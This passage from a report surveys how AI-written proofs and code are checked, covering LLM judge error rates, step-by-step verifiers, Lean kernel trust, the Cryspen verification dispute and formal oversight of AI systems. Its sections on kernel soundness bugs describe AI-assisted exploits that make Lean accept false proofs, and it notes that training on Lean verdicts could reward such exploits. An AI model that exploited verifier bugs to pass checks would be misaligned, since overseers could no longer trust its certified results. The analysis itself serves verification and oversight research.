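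The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven judges graded the same proofs, and the table shows results for three. The numbers marked "about" follow from the experts' pass rate and the published figures.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Flawed proofs among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 18% |
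| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 17% |

Approval from Llama 4 Maverick is little more informative than approval from a program that passes every proof, 32% of which are flawed. Gonzalez and colleagues consider GPT-5.2 Pro the strongest judge, but it still passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, partly because the valid proofs it rejected offset some of the flawed ones it accepted. A similar pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge agrees with the experts about individual proofs.

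The direction of the errors depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored them about 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts in complex analysis accepted routine steps without a derivation, while the judges required one.

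Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.17, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in their scores. Judges showed almost no preference for proofs by models from their own family.

Changing the instructions had little effect. GPT-5.2 Pro graded the proofs with two rubrics. One required sound logic and allowed steps that a specialist would find obvious, while the other also penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.69 with the first rubric and 0.67 with the second, and the average errors were 0.13 and 0.14. Judges that had to answer pass or fail were lenient in the same way.

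Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a judge's own standard of rigour affects its grades more than its instructions do. But the experts used only the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second one perfectly might have agreed with them less. The comparison shows that one change of rubric made little difference to one judge, but not whether a different procedure would help, such as making the judge examine one step at a time.

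### Checking one step at a time

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built a system of this kind. It works as follows:

1. A solver model writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. A second model, called the formalizer, rewrites the reasoning as a series of states. Each state is a list, in ordinary language, of what the argument has established and what it still has to find.
3. The formalizer gives each step from one state to the next a single justification, which can be a citation of a known result, a computation or a fact stated in the problem.
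4. Separate judges check the first state and every step.
5. A filter overrules a judge whose objections are all cosmetic. The system may also answer an objection by recording a standard convention as an extra assumption.
6. If objections remain, the system makes a limited number of repairs. It certifies the answer if every check succeeds, and otherwise declines to give one.

The judges apply a rule that Saldivar and Slivinski call completeness of change:

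Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ)

Here Δ is the set of changes between two consecutive states, and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the justification eᵢ permits. In the earlier example, the first state contains x² = 5x, the next contains x = 5, and the justification is "divide by x". This justification permits the change only if x ≠ 0 is already in the first state. If x is given as positive, the formalizer can add that fact, derive x ≠ 0 from it, and then divide. Otherwise, no justification permits adding x ≠ 0, and a judge should reject the argument.

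Saldivar and Slivinski argue that a hidden premise must either appear as an unjustified addition or leave the state incomplete. But if the state is incomplete, the judge still has to notice that the division needs x ≠ 0 when no line mentions it. A reader of ordinary prose has the same task, although it is probably easier for the judge, who sees one step at a time. The format also gives little protection if the formalizer misreads the problem, for instance by writing "at least" for "at most", and the judge of the first state misses the mistake.

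To test the format, Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 proofs in 15 subjects, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 with web search judged them step by step and also, in a single call, as whole proofs:

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by the whole-proof judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
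| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Of the eleven extra detections, nine are hidden premises and two are invented citations. This fits the theory, which predicts an advantage for these two kinds of error and none for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems.

However, the step-by-step method made many more calls to the model. Repeated readings alone helped GPT-5.6 Terra find more faulty code in Dong's experiment, so they may explain part of the gap here. Giving the whole-proof judge an equal number of calls would show how much they explain. The planted errors also didn't come from a generator that had learned to get past these judges.

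### What Theoria's certificates are worth

Saldivar and Slivinski ran the full system on 185 problems with known answers, taken from a checked part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The system certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the key, a precision of 91.4% (95% interval 84.5% to 95.4%). A certified answer has passed the system's checks but has not necessarily been proved. The precision measures only final answers, so some of the 96 may rest on faulty arguments.

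Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favorable" precision of 100%, but this figure deserves no weight because it counts all nine mismatches as defensible. A panel of four language models consistently sided with Theoria on only two of the nine and with the key on one, and it reached no consistent verdict on the other six.

The solver alone was right on 155 of the 185 problems, or 83.8%. Of the solver's original answers, the system certified 8 of the 30 wrong ones, a false-accept rate of 27%, and declined 58 of the 155 correct ones, a false-reject rate of 37%.

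A much simpler method did equally well. Two language models each rated their confidence in every answer as a whole, and Saldivar and Slivinski took each model's 105 highest-rated answers. Of these, 97 were correct for one model and 98 for the other. Keeping only the answers that at least two of the three methods accepted gave 102 correct out of 109, or 93.6%. Someone who only wants correct answers therefore has little reason to use the longer procedure. Its advantage would have to come from the written steps, which let a person see where an argument depends on a doubtful claim.

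Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) examined those written steps in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* They ran Theoria with open-weight models on 100 graduate-level science questions, three times each. The strongest set-up certified 105 of the 300 attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers matched the answer key. Outside language models assessed the certified arguments without seeing the key and accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of them, depending on how the researchers combined the verdicts. The one outside model that assessed all 105 arguments rejected 25 that had reached the right answer.

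The auditors saw shortened versions of the arguments, and no person or proof checker settled who was right, so some of the rejections may be mistakes. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat the share of correct answers as the share of valid arguments.

Gupta and colleagues also compared Theoria with voting. They drew eight answers per question from the solver, which took about as many output tokens as running Theoria, and kept the questions on which enough answers agreed. When voting answered the same share of questions as Theoria, its precision was 82.9%. Theoria's precision was 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

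Certified answers that relied on an added convention matched the answer key 78.4% of the time, compared with 96.3% for those that needed none, so users should treat the two groups separately. A refusal to certify often gives no information about whether the answer is correct. In a diagnostic run with a weaker set-up, 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion ended before any argument reached a judge, because the formalizer never produced a valid series of steps.

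### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, assess a solution without asking a model whether it is correct. Their method, Consequence-Based Utility, gives a model the solution as an example and then asks it related questions with known answers. The score is

U = (correct answers to the related questions) / (attempts)

The idea is that a correct solution contains a method that works on similar problems. One problem asks for a number connected with the Coxeter group of type D₈. The right solution shows that this is the number of the group's left cells, which are certain subsets of its elements, and arrives at 11,504. A wrong solution assumes that there are as many left cells as irreducible representations and arrives at 170. A related question asks for the same quantity for type E₇. A model that imitates the wrong solution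 would count irreducible representations instead of left cells and miss the known answer.

Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 research-level problems by mathematicians, who also wrote up to two related questions for each. Every problem came with one solution by a person and nine by language models. Reviewers who read the derivations had confirmed that four of the nine were correct and five were wrong. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b produced these results in the two roles:

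| Measure | As a judge | With Consequence-Based Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked solution is correct | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| A correct solution outranks a wrong one (ties count in part) | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| The human solution scores above the average wrong one | 48.6% | 82.9% |

Half of the ten solutions are correct, so a random choice would put a correct one first 50% of the time. Both methods used 64 runs per solution and a similar number of tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. The last row suggests that the judge undervalued human solutions, which were often short and relied on intuition.

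The judges sometimes did better than Consequence-Based Utility. With Qwen3-235B, the judge placed 80.0% of the correct solutions in its top five, compared with 74.2% for the new method. On a set of easier contest problems, gpt-oss-20b put a correct solution first 93.5% of the time as a judge and 85.6% with the new method. This is probably because a capable model can answer an easy question whatever it has just read. For example, a model asked to solve x² = 7x would probably include x = 0 even after seeing the faulty division by x. If the related questions are too hard, the model fails either way, so useful questions need to be of intermediate difficulty.

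Writing such questions is expensive. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each package of a problem, its related questions and their solutions. They also tried variants written by Gemini 3 Pro, on problems derived from published theorems. With their method, 72.1% of top-ranked solutions were correct, compared with 45.0% with the judge. But language models also decided which solutions were correct there, so the result shows only that automatically written questions may be workable.

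The method is better suited to choosing between solutions than to approving one, because a solution with the right idea but a serious gap may still help a model reach correct answers elsewhere. The score is also relative, so using it to approve solutions would require a pass mark checked against expert labels.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had received roughly 4,000 problems, and a typical result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published Lean versions of many proofs and warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

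About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that leaves about 216 for people to check. The experts in QEDBench spent around 45 minutes per proof on course-level mathematics, but major research results can take months or years to check. At one month each, 216 results would take one specialist 18 years.

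Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI said that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum because nobody could have checked the rest in one day.

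Independent checking since then has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and considered seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Infobae reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His expectation is informed, but it can't replace a count of confirmed results. At the end of October, Bañuelos's *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (2026) described young researchers who could not tell whether their problems were still open.

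Asking another model doesn't establish whether a proof is correct. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes consulting GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". Until an expert has checked that result, nobody knows whether the model found a real error or rejected a sound proof.

A Lean version of a proof does not necessarily show that the accompanying manuscript is correct. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI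 says its models may have found two different proofs. Formalising a proof instead of grading it, as Miranda recommends, can therefore establish a theorem without checking the written argument.

Judges may still help specialists decide what to read first. Suppose 194 of the 216 results without a Lean version are correct and 22 are wrong, and a judge has GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates in QEDBench. It would reject about 31 results, 14 of them wrong. A specialist who read those 31 first would find most of the errors quickly, but the other eight would be among the 185 results that the judge accepted. The judge's error rates on research mathematics could also be quite different from those in QEDBench.

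## What a proof checker certifies

Every judge discussed so far makes mistakes, and a team can only estimate how often. A team can instead require each output to come with evidence that a simple program can check. The generator can then be unreliable or even dishonest, because a wrong output should have no valid evidence. People still have to trust the checking program, but it can be short enough for them to read.

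### Checking results instead of programs

Manuel Blum, Sampath Kannan and other computer scientists developed this strategy from 1988 under the name program checking. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes their version, in which a checker is a fast program that uses random choices to accept or reject a single result of another program.

Matrix multiplication is a simple example. Suppose an untrusted program claims that C = AB, where all three are n × n matrices. The checker picks a list x of n random zeros and ones and tests whether

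A(Bx) = Cx

This test takes about 3n² multiplications, whereas the textbook method of computing AB takes n³. If C is right, it always passes. If even one entry is wrong, C fails with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that 20 tests with fresh random lists all miss the error is less than one in a million. Unlike a judge's error rate, which is an average over a sample of outputs, this bound holds for every wrong C. It holds even if someone designed C to deceive the checker, as long as they could not predict the random lists.

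A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by producing extra evidence, called a certificate, along with its answer. For example, a sorting program receives a list a and returns a list b, which must be in order and contain exactly the same items. Checking the order takes one reading of b. Checking that the items are the same is essentially as hard as sorting, unless the program also reports where each item came from. This report is a permutation π, where π(i) is the original position of the item that is now at position i. The checker tests three conditions:

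1. b(i) ≤ b(i + 1) for every neighbouring pair.
2. b(i) = a(π(i)) for every i.
3. The values of π are the positions 1 to N, with none repeated.

For the third condition, the checker keeps a row of N boxes and ticks box π(i) for each i. It rejects the output if that box already has a tick.

If a is (7, 3, 5), the right output is (3, 5, 7) with π = (2, 3, 1). A faulty program might drop the 5 and return (3, 3, 7), which is in order and has the right length. No permutation would make the checker accept this output, because both 3s would have to come from position 2. Sorting a million numbers typically takes about 20 million comparisons, while the checker needs only a couple of passes through the lists.

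The checker in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* is 14 lines long and has its own formal proof. Its conditions depend only on what sorting means, so it works for every sorting program. It rejects a correctly sorted list if the program reports the wrong permutation, so the guarantee is only against false accepts.

Some claims have much shorter certificates than their opposites. To certify that a logical formula can be true, it is enough to give one assignment of true and false to its variables that makes it true. A certificate that the formula can never be true must rule out every assignment and may be extremely long. Similarly, the failing inputs that ARBITER produced for faulty contest programs are short certificates that a program is wrong, but a certificate that a program is right must cover all its inputs, which usually requires a proof.

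### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is a piece of data whose type is the statement it proves. Checking a proof is therefore a form of type checking, like the check that stops a programmer from passing a word to a function that expects a number. Here is the second theorem from the `myMax` file, with a real proof in place of `sorry`:

```
theorem max_idempotent (a : Nat) :
  myMax a a = a := ite_self a
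```

`ite_self` is a theorem in Lean's library. It states that an if-then-else with the same value in both branches equals that value, whatever the condition is. The expression `ite_self a` is the proof term, which the kernel checks in three steps:

1. It works out the type of the proof term, which is `(if c then a else a) = a`. Here the condition `c` is `a ≤ a`.
2. It replaces `myMax a a` in the theorem's statement with its definition, `if a ≤ a then a else a`.
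3. It compares the type with the statement, finds that they match, and accepts the proof.

If someone submitted the same proof term for the commutativity theorem, `myMax a b = myMax b a`, the comparison would fail and the kernel would reject it.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof term, or they ask a language model for one. Neither needs to be reliable, because the kernel checks the resulting term. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes proof terms as certificates that people can store and recheck later with an independent program. It adds that such a design is not automatically sound, since the checker may contain errors.

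### What people still have to trust

Lean's reference manual separates honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. The manual then lists four checks, each stronger than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
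| Blue check marks in the editor | Detects an unfinished proof of the theorem itself | `sorry` in an earlier theorem that the proof uses |
| The `#print axioms` command | Lists every unproved assumption behind the theorem | Code that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
| `lean4checker` | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Corrupted proof files, or code that changes how Lean reads the statement |
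| `comparator` with an external checker | Isolates the submitted code and compares its theorem with a trusted statement | A bug that affects every checker, a hole in the isolation, or a wrong statement |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Three standard axioms are part of Lean's logic and harmless, but a generator could add its own, such as one stating the theorem it failed to prove. Lean also treats each `sorry` as a use of an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The `#print axioms` command reveals both added axioms and uses of `sorry`, even when they occur in another file.

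The command also shows whether a proof relies on compiled evaluation. To prove `myMax 7 3 = 7`, the kernel could calculate the left side by following the rules of the logic. With the tactic `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the function to machine code, runs it and records the result as an axiom. This is faster for large calculations, but people then have to trust the compiler and its runtime library as well as the kernel. The test in the gold `myMax` file uses `native_decide`, although the slower `decide` would work for such small numbers.

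Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how Lean can accept a proof of a false statement. When a function that extracts part of a string was asked for text at an extremely large position, it returned the empty string under Lean's logic, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so this was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The file fits in a screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine formalisation takes about 13 million lines.

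The false proof got blue check marks in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The kernel worked as designed, but it had received the compiled result as an axiom. `#print axioms` listed that axiom, so a team can block this kind of exploit by rejecting any proof that uses axioms beyond the three standard ones.

The remaining danger is the build. Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them, so a malicious file could take over the computer and fake the result of every later check. To use `comparator`, the user writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, exports the proof term, checks it outside the isolated environment and confirms that it proves the trusted statement.

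### Kernel bugs found in 2026

A soundness bug is an error that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on one. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1.

skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts an account of the bug by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. When a program defines certain data types inside one another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. Some parameters disappeared from that type, so the kernel never checked them, and Kumar's proof put an invalid expression among them. The proof had to send its definitions directly to the kernel, because Lean's usual front end would have caught the error. Lean's developers pushed a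 fix an hour after receiving the report.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameters, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped. Someone else had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 confirm that the bug in Lean's kernel could also be exploited through `comparator`, and recommend updating both kernels.

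It was one of several. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did not affect `comparator`. Lean's notes of 10 August 2026 list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used `comparator` without an external checker. Lean's notes of 21 August 2026 add more. The official kernel had all four faults in this table, which also covers nanoda and lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean:

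| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz "disproof") | Accepted the proof in an older version, because of a separate bug | Affected |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected |
| Results of comparisons that depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected the false proofs | Not reported |
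| Overflow of a 32-bit counter used to manage memory | Unaffected | Not reported |

Running current versions of all three kernels would probably have stopped each of these exploits. But `comparator` supports only the official kernel and nanoda, which both accepted the false proof in the second row. Independent kernels can also share mistakes, much as judges in a panel do. Lean4lean had the first fault because its code for these data types was ported from the official kernel. A proof can also exploit different bugs in different kernels, as Kumar's did.

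The trusted base is also larger than the kernel's source code. The counter was in the runtime the kernel uses. The bug was exploitable only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The August release also replaced an old version of the GMP arithmetic library, whose bugs could, in rare cases, have led Lean to accept wrong results.

*Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that ordinary testing is a weak defence against soundness bugs because they are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. Language models now search such cases systematically. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the third fault in the table using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits. According to Lean's notes of 14 September 2026, AI adversarial testing found three kernel soundness issues, some of which may be among those fixed in August. A developer who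 uses Lean's verdicts as training rewards should expect training to reinforce any such exploit a model finds.

The kernel is still more trustworthy than a judge, because each of these bugs had a definite cause that programmers could repair, and people can run stored proofs through the repaired kernel to see whether any relied on the bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants have had the same problem, citing soundness bugs in Isabelle. But a user who has to allow for deliberate exploits can't treat acceptance by one kernel as a guarantee.

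This matters most for proofs that nobody can read. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in number theory, in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. This check is strong evidence that the hypothesis has been proved, provided the formal statement is right. Agreement between kernels written by different people would strengthen that evidence, because an exploit hidden in the code would then have to work on every kernel.

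### Why undecidability is not an obstacle

No program can decide, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. Alan Turing showed that even deciding whether a program eventually stops is impossible in general. A proof checker avoids this problem because it only decides whether a given text is a valid proof. It checks the steps it is given, which is easier than finding them, as the generator must.

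The price is that a checker never accepts some correct programs. This Python function runs the Collatz procedure on a positive whole number:

```
def reaches_one(n: int) -> int:
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
    return 1
```

Suppose the specification requires the function to return 1 for every positive input. The function is correct if the Collatz conjecture is true, and computers have confirmed the conjecture for every input up to 2⁶⁸. But proving the function correct would also prove the conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do for nearly a century. Until someone succeeds, a checker has to reject the program. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so a checker might never be able to accept some correct programs.

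A programmer can often get around this by changing the program. For example, it is easy to prove that `reaches_one` always stops if it is changed to quit after a million steps and report a failure. Most useful programs work for reasons that their programmers can explain, so a proof usually exists, and the difficulty is finding it.

The kernel also rejects some valid proofs for practical reasons. For example, Lean's August release made it reject calculations with whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit.

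### The dispute over formal oversight

Some researchers want to supervise AI systems with the division of labour that Miranda proposes for mathematics, an approach they call scalable formal oversight. For software, people approve a short specification, and an AI system writes the program and its proof. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Anthropic, OpenAI and start-ups such as Axiom and Logical Intelligence hope to verify ordinary software in Lean this way. Experts can already verify software by hand, but it takes them years.

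Critics object that the method needs a formal specification, and most software has none. A specification can also be longer than the program it describes, as are the three theorems that fully describe `myMax` in this report's example. The method works best where the requirement is much simpler than the program. For example, a compression program can be long and intricate, but its main requirement is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

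Lean-zip, a compression library, has a Lean proof of this property for all data under a gigabyte. Kirancodes.me describes how its author gave a Claude agent a weekend to attack the library with fuzzing tools, which run a program on many generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the C code that Lean generated from the library, as quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

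The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and no specification covered that behaviour. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and which the proof assumes to be correct. In the discussion of *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), one commenter objected to the title because neither bug was in the proven code. That is true, but someone who runs the program is still exposed to both bugs.

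The main theorem also doesn't cover hostile files. It applies only when the decompressor receives a file that the library's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send it anything. Malformed input would need a separate theorem. The critics' point is therefore that people may write specifications wrongly and may also fail to think of everything they need to specify.

Another objection is that many questions about an AI system's output have no formal version. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) attempts only computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification. He distinguishes this from semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct in the real world.

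In one of Koomullil's experiments, an agent proposed actions on a computer's files, and Lean checked whether each action met a list of conditions. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had inserted, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked none of the harmless deletions and similar actions. It missed his target of 95% because the conditions did not cover the remaining unsafe actions.

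These objections limit the method's usefulness but do not rule it out where a short specification exists. For lean-zip, the proof ruled out a large class of errors that would otherwise have needed testing, and fuzzing found the errors it did not cover. The case against relying on formal proofs is strongest for broad claims, such as that an AI system is safe, because nobody knows how to state such a claim as a theorem.

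### Cryspen's verified cryptography

A dispute from February 2026 shows how much a real product can differ from what its proofs cover. Cryspen describes its cryptographic library libcrux as formally verified. In early February, the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. Cryspen replied with a post about the strengths and limits of formal verification. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* quotes the post's central claim that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Cryspen said one of the faults was in a fallback for a hardware-specific instruction and another was in an unverified wrapper around verified code.

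This defence, which the commenter also made for lean-zip, is fair but incomplete. Symbolic Software objects that the reply ignored the most serious faults. In one, a 32-bit message counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the software reuses a number that it must never use twice. With one common cipher, an attacker could then forge messages. A proof that treated the counter as an ordinary whole number would not reveal this fault, because whole numbers can increase forever without returning to zero.

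Symbolic Software then looked for errors in the verified part. It reported three, all connected with ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys. The first is in the specification of a step that expands a compressed number y of d bits. The standard requires

⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The specification had 1664 in place of 2^(d−1). With d = 1 and y = 1, the right result is 1665 and the specification gives 2496. Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for the five values of d that it lists. That is true for four of them, but when d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

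The second error is also in the specification, which adds two mathematical objects without first converting them to the same form. The third is a false lemma (a smaller statement used in a larger proof). It states that a function that reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, returns only 0 or 1.

In the first two cases, the running code was correct but the specification was wrong. Nobody could have finished proving that the code met the specification, because it didn't, and attempting the proofs would have exposed both specification errors. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that finished proofs would only have shown that the code met the wrong specification.

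The build never attempted them, because it listed the relevant module as "admitted", which has the same effect as `sorry`. Unless someone changed a setting, it also admitted modules that were slow to check, including the module with the false lemma. Symbolic Software found no automated process that changed the setting. Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file described its status as "lax".

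Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, including Symbolic Software, which sells security reviews. But the settings and formulas it cites are specific enough for others to check. None of the three findings is a fault in the code that runs, so they do not refute Cryspen's claim if "verified code" means that code. They still undermine the claim that the code was verified.

A buyer of such a library should therefore run the build with every proof enabled and ask for a list of the statements it still assumes without proof. In Lean, `#print axioms` gives the equivalent list for any theorem. Neither step would reveal the faulty message counter, so code outside the proofs still needs ordinary tests and fuzzing.

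## Judging whether a formal statement says what was meant

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem expresses what someone intended. This second property is called faithfulness, and a true, fully proved statement can lack it.

The two gold theorems for `myMax`, commutativity and idempotence, also hold for a function that returns the smaller number, and for many other functions. The last column below refers to the three-theorem candidate from the first section, which states that the result is at least `a`, at least `b`, and equal to one of them.

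| Function | Order never matters | Returns `a` for `a` and `a` | All three candidate theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | Holds | Holds | Hold |
| Smaller number | Holds | Holds | Fail |
| Greatest common divisor | Holds | Holds | Fail |
| Average, rounded down | Holds | Holds | Fail |
| First argument | Fails | Holds | Fail |
| Sum | Holds | Fails | Fail |

If inputs and outputs are limited to whole numbers from 0 to 9, the two gold theorems still allow 10⁴⁵ functions, because the function can return any of ten values for each of the 45 unordered pairs of unequal numbers. Adding the test `myMax 7 3 = 7` fixes the value for one pair and leaves 10⁴⁴ functions. The three-theorem candidate allows only one function.

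The listing is a simplified version of the benchmark's file, so the full file may contain more theorems. Another simplified listing by Miranda and colleagues has a similar gap. Its function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The only theorem states that raising the threshold never changes the answer from yes to no, which is also true of a function that always returns no.

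A theorem can also be vacuous, which means that it holds for a reason unrelated to the program. Here is an example for `myMax`:

```
theorem max_is_sum (a b : Nat)
  (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b < a) :
  myMax a b = a + b := by omega
```

The conclusion is absurd, but no two numbers satisfy both conditions, so the theorem applies to no input. The arithmetic tactic `omega` finds the contradiction and completes the proof. The file contains no `sorry`, and `#print axioms` would show nothing suspicious. In real files the contradiction is harder to see, because the conflicting conditions may be in separate definitions.

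### The case for judging only statements

In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda extends the division of labour from the first section and argues that researchers should stop building benchmarks for judges of written proofs. Miranda considers the proof the easier part once the formal statement is right, and concludes that judges are needed only for the statement. Miranda criticises QEDBench for devoting all its expert grading to proofs, which Lean could check.

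The argument applies only to mathematics that someone can formalise. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean version, and people and judges have to grade the written proofs until Lean versions exist. Formalising a result in a new field may also require dozens of new definitions. A reviewer has to check these because an error in a definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, so even a one-line statement can take a long time to review.

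Miranda also contrasts the kernel with panels of judges, who can all be wrong together. The contrast is fair, although the kernel bugs in the previous section show that the difference is a matter of degree.

Miranda acknowledges that no formal procedure can settle whether a statement is faithful to the intention behind it, because that intention is not a formal object. An evaluator has to compare the statement with something else, such as a reference written by a person or a description in English, and either can be wrong or ambiguous.

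### How well coding agents write theorems

VeriBench's results give some idea of how well agents choose and state theorems. The table covers four of the five systems in the July version. A file that does not typecheck counts as having no proved theorems.

| System | Files that typecheck | Its own theorems that it proved | Estimated equivalence with gold theorems (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 |
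| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single call | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 4.3% | 0.156 |

Gemini's row covers a different set of tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The last column contains estimates by the Sonnet 4.6 judge. Nobody has reported how well this judge agrees with human raters. A score of 0.10 corresponds to a rating of about 1 out of 10.

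The second and third rows use the same model. Claude Code could run Lean and correct its errors, while the single call had no feedback but included one example gold file. Feedback raised the share of files that typecheck from 31% to 100%, but the estimated equivalence stayed almost the same. One would expect this if Lean's error messages help an agent write valid theorems but not choose the right ones.

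Miranda and colleagues conclude that formulating theorems is at least as serious a bottleneck as proving them. The low scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. An agent has to guess which properties the curator chose, and a judge of equivalence may mark it down for stating something stronger. No human expert attempted the same task, so it is unclear what a good score would be. If two experts working separately also wrote theorems that the judge rated at 0.1, the score would mostly measure how many reasonable choices there are.

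The results also give little support to Miranda's view that the proof is the easy part, since even Codex proved fewer than a quarter of the theorems it chose.

### When the reference is wrong

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, does not rely on a judge. An agent reads an English description and writes a formal specification without seeing the human-written reference. It must then prove in Lean that the two specifications are equivalent.

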